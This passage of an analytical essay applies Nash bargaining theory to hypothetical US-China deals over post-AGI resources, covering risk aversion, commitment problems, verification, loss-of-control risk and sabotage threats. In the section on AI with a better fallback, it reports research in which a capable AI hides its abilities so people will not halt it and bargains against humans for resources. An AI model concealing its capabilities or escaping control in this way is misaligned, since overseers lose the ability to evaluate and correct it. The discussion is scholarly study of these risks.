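| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 | 7,360 | 5,500 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 8,850 | 6,990 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9,850 | 9,560 |

Under the Nash solution, the favourite's percentage share is never more than two points below its percentage chance of winning. A country with a 90 per cent chance, for example, would control 9,000 units on average if it raced, and it gets 8,850 by signing. Risk aversion gives the two countries a reason to make a deal, but when they are equally averse it hardly affects the terms.

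According to a summary of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, deals made under ignorance tend to reflect "mutual benefit rather than bargaining power". That seems too strong unless the odds are close to even. An early deal protects the eventual loser, which would get 1,150 units instead of 1 in the 90 per cent case. But each percentage point of probability is worth roughly 100 units in the bargaining, so the deal still rewards expected power.

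Halving the surplus gives the weaker side much more than the Nash solution does. This is because the Nash solution uses the value each side places on its gains, and the weaker side values its first units very highly. With 1,150 units, it already has almost four-fifths of the largest gain in value it could get. Halving the units requires a common measure of the two sides' gains, which Nash's theory doesn't need. Resources might provide one, but the favourite would have to agree to use it.

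### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

The surplus falls as the odds move away from even, because the favourite needs more and more to give up its chance of taking everything. Forethought shows that the expected surplus also falls over time, whatever the odds are today. If both sides use all the information they share, their best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds, which already reflect any change they can foresee. News can move the odds either way, but a move towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it.

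Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance today, and next year's news will move that to 70 or 90 per cent with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units now. Next year it will be either 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685.

The United States, as the favourite, may still want to wait. If the two sides split the surplus equally, it gets about 5,790 units today. If it waits, it gets either 5,310 or 6,990, a gamble it values at about 6,090. The paper answers that China can offer the United States the extra 300 units to sign now. China gets 4,210 units today and values waiting at 3,760, so it would still be better off than if it waited.

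With these numbers, the Nash solution makes this side payment unnecessary, because the United States gets about 7,850 units by settling today and values waiting at about 7,800. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, describe a condition called disagreement point concavity, under which no party does worse by settling immediately than by waiting to learn the disagreement point. Splitting the surplus units in half is better for the weaker side than the Nash solution, but it violates that condition in this example and so gives the stronger side a reason to stall.

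### A real veil and a hypothetical one

Political scientists had already noticed that uncertainty can make agreement easier. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, contrasted Rawls's veil of ignorance with a "veil of uncertainty", a term from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect them over time. This is closer to Rawls's 1958 account, which hid only the future, than to the full veil in his 1971 account.

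Real uncertainty about who will lead gives a self-interested government a reason to sign a deal, whereas the hypothetical uncertainty of Rawls's veil of ignorance persuades only those already willing to reason as if they did not know their position. If both countries are equally likely to lead, the two kinds of uncertainty may produce the same equal split.

But the real veil is partial, as Forethought acknowledges. The two governments know their odds, and a side with a 90 per cent chance of winning will bargain accordingly. They also know how cautious they are. Lippman and McCardle (2012), in *Embedded Nash Bargaining*, prove that caution still lowers a party's Nash share when the disagreement payoff is random. In their example of a lawsuit over $1 million, one side would win $405,000 on average at trial, but it is so much more cautious than its opponent that it settles for about $200,000.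 The effect could be just as large in Forethought's example. If the odds were even, and the United States valued resources linearly while China valued them logarithmically, the Nash solution would give the United States about 8,620 units and China 1,380.

The real veil, the two countries' uncertainty about who will win, is also temporary. Rawls's original position is only a way of reasoning, so people can return to it whenever they want to test a principle. But once one country has won the race, its government will never again be unsure whether it might lose.

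And the real veil covers only the contenders. A third country with no chance of winning has nothing to bargain with. If the deal needed its signature, the three-party Nash solution, which maximises the product of all three gains, would give it about 1,960 units at even odds between the other two. But the United States and China can divide everything without it, and more than 190 states are in roughly this position. Behind Rawls's veil, by contrast, the American and Chinese representatives would have to consider that they might represent one of those states.

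### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The paper assumes that both sides agree on p, which is doubtful. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap between the countries' best models at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. A month earlier, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Nobody can convert any of these figures into a probability of winning, so each government can believe whatever value of p suits it.

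Disagreement of this kind is one of the standard explanations for war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that rational states sometimes fight, even though a settlement would spare both sides the losses, partly because each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to AI. Satellites can help analysts estimate a data centre's capacity, but they can't show which algorithms it runs, and the problem will get worse as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the balance of power, and fear that it is shifting, could themselves be severely destabilising.

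In Forethought's example, a deal is still possible when both countries are quite overconfident. If each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each needs at least 3,981 units to accept a deal, and the two demands together fit within the 10,000 available. No deal is possible once both are more than about 92 per cent sure. If each country instead values units by their square root, that limit drops to about 70 per cent, so how serious the objection is depends heavily on how much governments fear losing.

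The two countries might avoid arguing over the odds if each promised to support the other should it win. Suppose they agree that the winner will give the loser 1,000 units, a tenth of the total. At even odds, each country would value this deal as highly as a guaranteed 3,000 units, whereas it would value racing without the deal at only 100. The treaty would not have to state who is ahead, and a country would refuse it only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 98 per cent. This comes closer to Rawls's idea of a rule that each side could accept from either position. However, the winner would still keep nine-tenths of the total, and the deal works only if the winner keeps its promise.

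### The winner's reason to break the deal

The two countries can easily promise an equal split when their odds are even. But if the United States later becomes 99 per cent sure of winning, breaking the promise will be worth as much to it as a guaranteed 9,120 units, compared with 5,000 for keeping it. Without some penalty for breaking the deal, a country would abandon an equal split once its chance of winning passed 92 per cent, the same limit above which it would have refused to sign.

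Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why this can ruin a bargain that both sides want. A state that is weak now but expects to become strong has to promise its rival a good share of the future, or the rival will attack while it still has the advantage. But once the state is strong, it will not accept less than it could take by force, so it can credibly promise only what would be left over. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from agreeing.

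Suppose a state's chance of winning a war will soon rise from 50 to 100 per cent, and both it and its rival are patient. In Powell's model of preventive war, the rival then does better by fighting immediately unless the war would destroy at least a third of what they are fighting over. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than that, which is some reassurance, but a state that expected a limited war might still choose to fight.

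AI makes the problem worse because the winner may be beyond punishment. States often keep treaties because other states would retaliate or stop trading with them if they didn't. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these penalties, so its rivals would have to rely entirely on its goodwill. It argues that the rivals might rationally start a war to avoid this, even though they would gladly share the benefits of the winner's AI if the winner could guarantee their safety.

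Forethought replies that a deal can be worth making even if it might fall apart. That is clearly right if signing has no downside, since at even odds any chance of getting 5,000 units is better than none. But signing could hurt a country that slows down while its rival cheats. If American cheating would cut China's chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent, China should sign an equal split only if it thinks the deal is more than about 41 per cent likely to hold.

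### Balanced growth, verification and expiry dates

Forethought mainly proposes to enforce the deal by splitting one enormous promise into many small ones. The two countries would grow in proportion, each ready to retaliate if the other grew too fast. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The paper compares the arrangement to the SALT and START treaties on nuclear arms, which relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, which kept each side vulnerable and gave it less to gain from breaking the agreement.

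Powell's analysis gives this proposal some support. He discusses a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that provides military strength, so every concession weakens the side that makes it. The states never fight as long as each concession shifts the balance of power gradually, but they may fight if a small concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in power. Balanced growth would therefore be promising if AI capabilities turned into military power smoothly. A decisive strategic advantage seems more like a sudden jump, however, and the paper concedes that a country might acquire the key technologies in secret.

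Verification inspections that reveal how advanced each programme is will also reveal who is ahead, removing the uncertainty that made a generous deal possible. This suggests that the two countries should agree on shares before inspections begin. Economists have found a similar effect in models of environmental treaties, where learning more about costs and benefits can make cooperation less successful. *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2012) proposes a system of transfers between countries that reduces the harm from learning and may even turn it into a benefit. The side payments in Forethought's paper play a comparable role, but they encourage countries to sign early and do nothing to stop a later breach.

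The paper also suggests that AI could enforce the terms. Each country could give AI systems authority to retaliate against violations, or to damage its own assets if it broke the deal. The two countries could also jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter either of them. The first two methods still need inspection, because a country would have to show that its enforcement system would act against it. A joint force would have to be stronger than either country, so capturing it would be another way to win the race. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

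A more modest option is to give the agreement an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. A deal on AI could similarly cover only the resources the two countries are likely to use in the next 20 years.

An expiry date makes signing less frightening and may also make the terms easier to settle. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to hold out for better terms at the start. A permanent division of future resources would presumably lead to very hard bargaining, and delay reduces the surplus. The drawback of an expiry date is that relative power affects the terms again when the deal ends. If the United States were by then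 99 per cent sure of winning, the Nash solution would give it 9,850 units. Both countries could foresee this and race to be the stronger one on that day.

### Signing before anyone has thought it through

Even an enforceable deal might be bad. Forethought distinguishes between regretting a gamble because it went badly and realising later that one's reasons for taking it were poor. A government might give away resources because it can't yet imagine what it would do with them. The paper's example is Russia in the 1990s, when the state distributed vouchers for shares of the national wealth and most people quickly sold theirs for very little.

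The paper's suggested safeguards include a limit on how much anyone can commit and a clause that cancels the deal if a future AI model judges that it was misconceived. These seem better suited to deals between individuals, which the paper also discusses, than to deals between great powers. A country that had pulled ahead would have a strong reason to argue that the original terms were a mistake, and nobody could easily make it accept a ruling to the contrary.

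Owen Cotton-Barratt went further in a reply to Forethought and finm's forum post on the paper (2026). He suggested that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly. This would avoid locking in today's mistakes. But the successors would know who had won, so the weaker side would depend on the winner's fairness, which the early deal was supposed to prevent.

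Another commenter, OscarD, suggested that the two countries build a single superintelligence together and each have some influence in its "moral parliament". That might solve the enforcement problem, although the countries would still have to bargain over how much influence each got. Michael Dickens replied that if they were willing to cooperate, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. Forethought's example assumes that the winner of the race gets to keep and use its 10,000 units. On that assumption, only a country with less than a 25 per cent chance of winning would prefer a freeze, which would leave each country with its present 10 units. Dickens favours a freeze because the winner might not get to keep and use what it wins.

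## A leading state that may lose control of its AI

In the examples so far, we have assumed that a state that builds advanced AI alone will be able to use it. If the AI might escape its builder's control, the ability to build it alone is worth less in the talks. State A's fallback of 0.6 allows for accidents that A would survive, but not for losing control of the AI.

Suppose that A's solo project has a 50 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, which would be worth nothing to either state. The fallbacks halve from (0.6, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.05), and A's share under the linear formula falls from 0.75 to 0.625. A's position weakens, even though loss of control would ruin both states, because A's fallback drops by 0.3 and B's by only 0.05. When A could count on 0.6 from building alone, it had reason to refuse an even split. On these numbers, any risk above about 17 per cent makes an even split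 better for A than building alone.

An equal loss to both states has no such effect. If A's project were certain to lower each state's payoff by 0.1, the fallbacks would be (0.5, 0) and A would still get 0.75. The surplus would grow from 0.3 to 0.5, so both states would have more reason to agree, but the terms would be the same. Making the catastrophe equally worse for both doesn't change the terms either. If loss of control were worth −1 to each state, a 50 per cent risk would make the fallbacks (−0.2, −0.45), and A's share would still be 0.625.

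That last result depends on A building the AI if talks fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between two developers, similarly reduces the leader's expected winnings by the harm from a global catastrophe, and the total can be negative. A state facing a payoff of −0.2 would do better not to build. If not building is worth zero to both states, their fallbacks are equal, so they get equal shares. A could keep 0.625 only by committing in advance to build anyway, which would make the catastrophe a threat in Nash's sense.

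The joint project might also escape control. If it were as risky as A's own project, the risk would reduce the value of agreement and disagreement in the same proportion, and A would get 0.75 again. If the risk were 20 per cent for the joint project and 50 per cent for A's, A would get about 0.66. A leader who thinks that sharing control does little for safety therefore has no reason to ask for less.

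### Using a lead to buy safety

A large lead may make a solo project safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses a 2024 argument by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States should stay well ahead so that it can use part of its lead for safety work.

A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives this argument some support. The follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because most of its early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's scenario, which is an illustration and not an estimate, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. If the leader pauses alone for a year and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27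 per cent. But the leader can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, while a joint pause of two years reduces the chance to 7 per cent.

The table applies these risks to the linear example, treating catastrophe as worth nothing.

| If talks fail | If they succeed | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (80% risk) | Two-year joint pause (7%) | 0.55 |
| A pauses alone for a year (29%) | Two-year joint pause (7%) | 0.69 |
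| A pauses alone for a year (29%) | One-year joint pause (27%) | 0.74 |

A leader that would act carefully on its own therefore keeps most of its bargaining power. The 7 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes its project. If the second country's project stays dangerous, Gan's figure for the two-year pause is 79 per cent.

B might also doubt that A would pause alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Aschenbrenner assumed a US government that cared about safety, and finds little sign that the current one does.

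### Whether a leader would join a treaty

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when a leading state would sign. The guarantees in the title are devices on AI chips that would let states verify, or even restrict, how others use them. In the model, cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The expected value of racing is

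U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W)

where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W) is the state's chance of winning if it doesn't.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. They say that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning may still find it worthwhile to join. At exactly 1.5 and 10 per cent, however, racing is worth 1.08 to that leader, so it would narrowly prefer to stay out. It would join if the risk were above about 17 per cent. Above 33 per cent, even a state certain to win would join. (The paper gives the formula for this last threshold as 1/U(W), apparently by mistake for 1 − 1/U(W).)

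A cooperative value of 1 for each side is a very equal agreement, and Aarne and Petrie note that the laggard could offer concessions to a leader who refused it. Here, a concession worth slightly more than 0.08 would be enough. The laggard could concede far more and still do better than by racing, which is worth only 0.27 to it.

But the leader can bargain for more than the minimum it would accept. If each concession gives the leader exactly what the laggard loses, the Nash solution gives the leader 1.405 and the laggard 0.595. Raising the risk to 50 per cent reduces the leader's payoff to 1.225. At that risk, the leader would gain from an equal agreement, but it would still have enough bargaining advantage to get a better one.

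Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If defeat counts as better than catastrophe, racing becomes more attractive to both sides, but especially to the laggard, which is more likely to lose. The leader would then be harder to persuade to join an equal treaty, yet would get less from the Nash solution.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

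*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The risk is zero if a pausing state wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing control costs both states an amount C. In the harshest version, losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 0.

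When states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Whether that gain is worth the extra danger depends on C. The table shows the value of C, calculated from the paper's formulas, above which a state does better by pausing.

| The state's chance if both choose the same policy | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
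|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50%, with a safe loss worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 14.8 |

At even odds, if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. A moratorium then depends more on trust than on sacrifice. If C is below 1.6, both race. For an official who thinks losing to a rival is as bad as losing control of AI, C is zero in the harshest version, so that official would race.

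The leader is easier to persuade than the laggard in this model, but harder in Aarne and Petrie's. This is because a pause here doesn't require the states to share anything. One state still wins, without the risk of catastrophe, and a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning keeps that chance. The laggard has to accept a one-in-five chance and give up the opportunity to catch up by cutting corners.

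Gan's agreement also preserves each country's share of control. With his illustrative payoffs, a country holding 60 per cent gains 1.62 from a joint pause and its rival gains 1.38, because the country with more control has more to lose in a catastrophe. If they also bargained over the shares, the Nash solution would reduce the leader's share to about 57 per cent. Keeping the current shares can therefore favour the leader more than bargaining over them.

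Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes all the danger, which probably makes it look better than it is. They also acknowledge that a state that lost the race might continue and build its own superintelligence later.

### The advantage of not believing in the danger

A government bargains using its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. The table shows A's share in the linear example when each state calculates its fallback from its own beliefs and knows what the other believes.

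| | B sees no risk | B sees a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **A sees no risk** | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| **A sees a 50% risk** | 0.6 | 0.625 |

Believing in the danger leaves A 0.15 worse off, whatever B believes. A does best when it dismisses the danger and B believes in it. So A has a reason to sound unconcerned even if it is privately worried, and B has a reason to warn A even if B itself is not worried. Because of these incentives, each can dismiss the other's statements as tactics.

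*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) largely sets this difficulty aside. It assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that if the two were willing to negotiate, both would regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. But a government might enter talks for other reasons, such as slowing a rival or avoiding accidents between armed forces.

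In public, the two governments seem to disagree. In September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Ten days later at the White House, President Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their positions were much the same in November, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

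At the September summit, Trump and Xi still agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement requires the leading state to give up any of its lead.

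This looks like the top right corner of the table, where the leader dismisses the danger and the follower takes it seriously. The statements are weak evidence of what either government believes, though, because each would take the same position to gain an advantage.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise how damaging it would be to lose control of AI. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. But most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024. ABC News notes that Trump began his second term by revoking his predecessor's order on AI oversight, and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026.

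### When the AI has the better fallback

Loss of control need not be a single disaster. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI systems as two parties dividing one unit of resources, using the weighted Nash bargaining solution. It assumes only that AI systems behave as if they had their own goals, which may differ from people's, and that each side can affect how well the other does.

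An AI that doesn't care about people leaves them resources only in return for what they supply, such as labour and chips. If it could produce 70 per cent of its full output without them, their cooperation is worth the other 30 per cent, which is the most they can get. Suppose the technology also makes the resources people hold five times as productive. In Mohseni's formula, people then need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. They can get this much through exchange only while the AI would produce less than 80 per cent of its full output without them.

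Humans also have leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI when cooperation fails, but a loss of fixed size matters less as the AI's output grows. Even an AI that needs people may not treat them well. With enough bargaining power, it can give them no more than they would get without a deal, or the minimum that keeps them working if that is higher. Both sides may prefer this to conflict, although people would have been better off if the AI had never existed. Gauthier's proviso is based on a similar comparison, and the masters' offer to their slaves violates the proviso.

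State A's fallback of 0.6 therefore depends partly on a later bargain with its own AI. If A expected to keep only half of that (0.3), and B's fallback did not change, A's share in the talks with B would fall to 0.6.

A may struggle to discover how weak its position is. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI can do better by hiding its ability, whether or not its goals match theirs. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common, tests will not reveal which systems are capable. People may also halt development, even when this leaves both sides worse off, because they expect worse terms later, as declining states do in Powell's model.

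The conclusion depends on Mohseni's assumption that AI will become less dependent on people as it improves. New kinds of human work could keep AI dependent on people, and an AI that cared enough about people would leave them well off even if it didn't need them. An AI that could get everything it wanted without touching human resources might leave people alone. If AI remains a tool, whoever controls it is the stronger party, and B is bargaining with A as before.

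Mohseni's last result concerns who would hold the remaining leverage. If an AI could get the same chips or electricity from either A or B, competition between them would leave each with only what it would get without a deal, however much the AI needed the supplies. A and B could avoid this by controlling the supply together. People in countries that supplied nothing the AI needed would still have no leverage, and would depend on how A and B chose to treat them.

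## Threats to sabotage or starve a rival's AI project

So far, state A's fallback has depended on what A can build alone and how safely. But B can lower that fallback by damaging A's project, and A can lower B's by withholding the chips B needs. Either ability can change the terms of an agreement, even if neither state uses it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrence strategy based on sabotage. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seems about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage its project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Every state expects this, which should deter it from trying to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the leading AI powers were already in this position.

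Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that experts disagree widely about how likely states are to attack a rival's AI programme, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think an attack most likely. Some analysts doubt that AI could give any state a decisive strategic advantage, because that state would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest reply that a rival's fear of domination could be enough to cause an attack, whether or not domination is possible. An attacker would also have difficulty timing the attack, because it has to know when the project is close to success.

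The United States already withholds chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which avoided the need to import them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

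A government can get better bargaining terms by restricting a rival's access to chips, even if it only meant to slow the rival down. In Forethought's example of a race for 10,000 units of resources, suppose a chip rule raised the US chance of winning from 60 to 75 per cent. The US share under the Nash bargaining solution would rise from 5,940 units to 7,360, even if American negotiators never mentioned chips.

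### What a threat is worth

In the linear example, the fallbacks are (0.6, 0.1) and A gets 0.75. Suppose A can commit to harming B by 0.2 if the talks fail, which would also lower A's own fallback by 0.05. Suppose also that B can commit to sabotage that would lower A's fallback from 0.6 to 0.2 and B's own by 0.05.

| Who makes a threat | Fallbacks (A, B) | Combined value if talks fail | A's share of an agreement |
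|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| A only | (0.55, −0.1) | 0.45 | 0.825 |
| B only | (0.2, 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| Both | (0.15, −0.15) | 0 | 0.65 |

Each threat raises the threatener's share by half the difference between the harm it would do to the rival and the loss the threatener would suffer by carrying it out. B's threat is worth more than A's because A has more to lose. When both states make threats, A ends up with less than if neither had, so threats can make the shares more equal as well as help one state dominate. In laboratory experiments, too, people with a destructive option gained most from it when their partner had the better fallback.

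Appeals to fairness could not bring A's share below 0.6, because A could always leave and build alone. B's threat of sabotage can push the share lower by reducing the value of leaving to 0.2. The threat does not have to be reliable to affect the bargain. If the sabotage had an even chance of working, A's fallback would be worth 0.4 on average and its share would be 0.675.

### How Nash modelled threats

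Nash's 1953 bargaining model has two stages, as *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) explains. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks break down, and these plans determine the threat point. The parties then agree on the best joint outcome and share the gains over that point. Since both know how they will share the gains, each chooses the plan that will get it the best final terms, even if carrying out that plan after a breakdown would hurt it.

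The result is simple when the parties can transfer value to each other one for one. Let s be their largest possible joint payoff. Let d be the value of a zero-sum game in which A tries to make its own payoff minus B's as large as possible, and B tries to make it as small as possible. Then

A gets s/2 + d/2

B gets s/2 − d/2

Only the difference between the payoffs matters in the second game, because the parties split the gains equally. Braithwaite used the same kind of contest to find his musicians' threat point.

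For the two states, s is 1. A's threat increases its lead by 0.15 whatever B does, and B's threat reduces that lead by 0.35 whatever A does. Both therefore make their threats, so d is 0.3 and A gets 0.65, as in the last row of the table.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach this formula by splitting any game into a cooperative part, in which the players have identical payoffs, and a competitive part, which is zero-sum. The result is called the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive. In their example, one hot-dog vendor makes $3 per customer and another makes $1. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80, and the vendors split the customers equally if they choose the same place. They earn the most together, $680, if the first vendor takes the beach and the second takes the airport. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make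 $300 and $100. The coco value starts with an equal split of the $680, or $340 each, then adds half of the first vendor's $200 lead to his share and subtracts it from the second's, giving them $440 and $240. The first vendor therefore pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

According to *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013), the major theories of bargaining with chosen threats all agree on this value for two players who can make side payments. The formula also assumes binding agreements and risk-neutral players, so it fits the linear example but not the curved one, where B is risk-averse.

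Kohlberg and Neyman extend the formula to many parties. If a large number of people can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth about 25 per cent of total output. With two regulators, their positions are together worth 42 per cent if both must approve, but only 8.5 per cent if approval from either is enough. A state that controls an essential step in making chips is in a similar position to the single regulator, and would lose much of its leverage if buyers found an independent second source. The threat of punishment also weakens the single regulator's position, which is worth only a quarter as much if the regulator expects a punishment equal to half the output lost through refusing.

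### A reward for inventing harms

Suppose A discovers a way to do $1,000 of harm to B at no cost to itself. The largest joint payoff stays the same, because no sensible agreement would include the harm. But A's advantage over B if bargaining breaks down grows by $1,000, so the coco value gives A another $500. Diffractor uses this example in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* to show that the coco value gives everyone an incentive to invent worse ways of hurting each other.

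A threat can bring a large reward even when carrying it out would be expensive. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000, but the coco value would give her $4,750.

Diffractor (a pseudonym) traces the problem to one of the coco value's axioms, that a player can never lose by gaining an extra option. The axiom fails in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car happens to have no steering wheel, the other driver will swerve, but if it has one, the other driver can reasonably ask its owner to swerve half the time.

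If A could do nothing except harm B, B might well pay for some protection. Under the axiom, A must get at least as much when it also has harmless options, so B would have to pay A not to harm it deliberately. Diffractor rejects this step, since B can be willing to pay for protection from harm that A cannot avoid causing and still refuse to pay when A could simply choose not to cause it.

### Whether the threats are believable

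In the table, A and B would each lose 0.05 by carrying out their threats after the talks had failed, and neither would gain anything. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats generally have this weakness, because carrying them out is harmful to the threatener or irrational.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished statements called threats that may only describe what a state would want to do anyway, such as fighting if attacked, from threats to do something it would rather not do. To make the second kind, a state has to bind itself, perhaps by staking its reputation or by handing the decision to an agent with different incentives. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties deal with each other repeatedly.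 That may be true of trade disputes, but a state that expects to lose an AI race for good has little use for a reputation afterwards.

B might not need to commit itself to sabotage, because sabotage could be in its interest anyway. B would have had 0.3 if A did not exist, and A's solo project reduces this to 0.1. Suppose sabotage would set A back enough to raise B's payoff to 0.2, but B would lose 0.05 by carrying it out. B would then get 0.15 by attacking and 0.1 by doing nothing, so its threat would be credible. The fallbacks for A and B would be (0.2, 0.15), and A would get 0.525 from the bargain. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is most plausible in this form. The threat becomes a bluff again if B would lose more from A's retaliation than it gained from the attack.

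### Counting only what each side would really do

As a remedy, Diffractor suggests counting a plan towards the disagreement point only if it would be the party's best response to the other's plan once talks had failed. The parties would still maximise their joint payoff and split the gains equally.

If neither state would benefit from carrying out its threat, this rule removes both threats. The fallbacks return to (0.6, 0.1), and A gets 0.75 instead of the 0.65 it got when both states made threats. B is worse off because its threat was stronger. The rule does not affect A's ability to build alone. If B would gain from sabotage, its warning still counts and A gets 0.525.

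In that case A may do better by giving B less reason to attack. Suppose A guarantees B at least 0.2 if the talks fail, which lowers A's own fallback by 0.1. B would no longer gain from sabotage, which would leave it with only 0.15, so the fallbacks would be (0.5, 0.2). A's share would be 0.65, or 0.125 more than without the guarantee.

Patell and Guest call guarantees of this kind "restraint". The United States would commit not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They criticise a later paper by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, without considering whether a state could earn that trust. But they also say trust would be hard to earn, because a dominant state might ignore the usual penalties for breaking its word, and the officials who make the promise may not be the ones who have to keep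 it. Restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure that domination is possible, or expect to catch up later, because they then need less reassurance.

Diffractor calls the best-response rule fairly dissatisfying, mainly because it often allows more than one disagreement point. In the game of chicken, swerving is the best response to a driver who goes straight, and going straight is the best response to one who swerves. Each driver would want the disagreement point in which the other swerves. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, and neither would gain by disobeying it, but many such arrangements are possible, and the drivers would have to bargain over which to use.

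A commenter on the post objected that someone who chooses a policy in advance can choose to go straight whatever happens, and may benefit from doing so, so it is not obvious why the theory should disregard that choice. The commenter added that the rule gives parties a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. For instance, a government that cultivated a real desire for revenge would make retaliation its best response.

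### The ROSE value

A more ambitious remedy, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, replaces the contest over who can get further ahead with a hypothetical in which chance decides which party moves first.

Suppose A moves first. It chooses an action, assuming that B will respond selfishly unless paid to do otherwise. It then offers B just enough to choose the response that is best for the two of them together, and keeps the rest. The most A can extract this way is

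E_A = the largest value, over A's actions, of (the best joint payoff − B's best selfish payoff)

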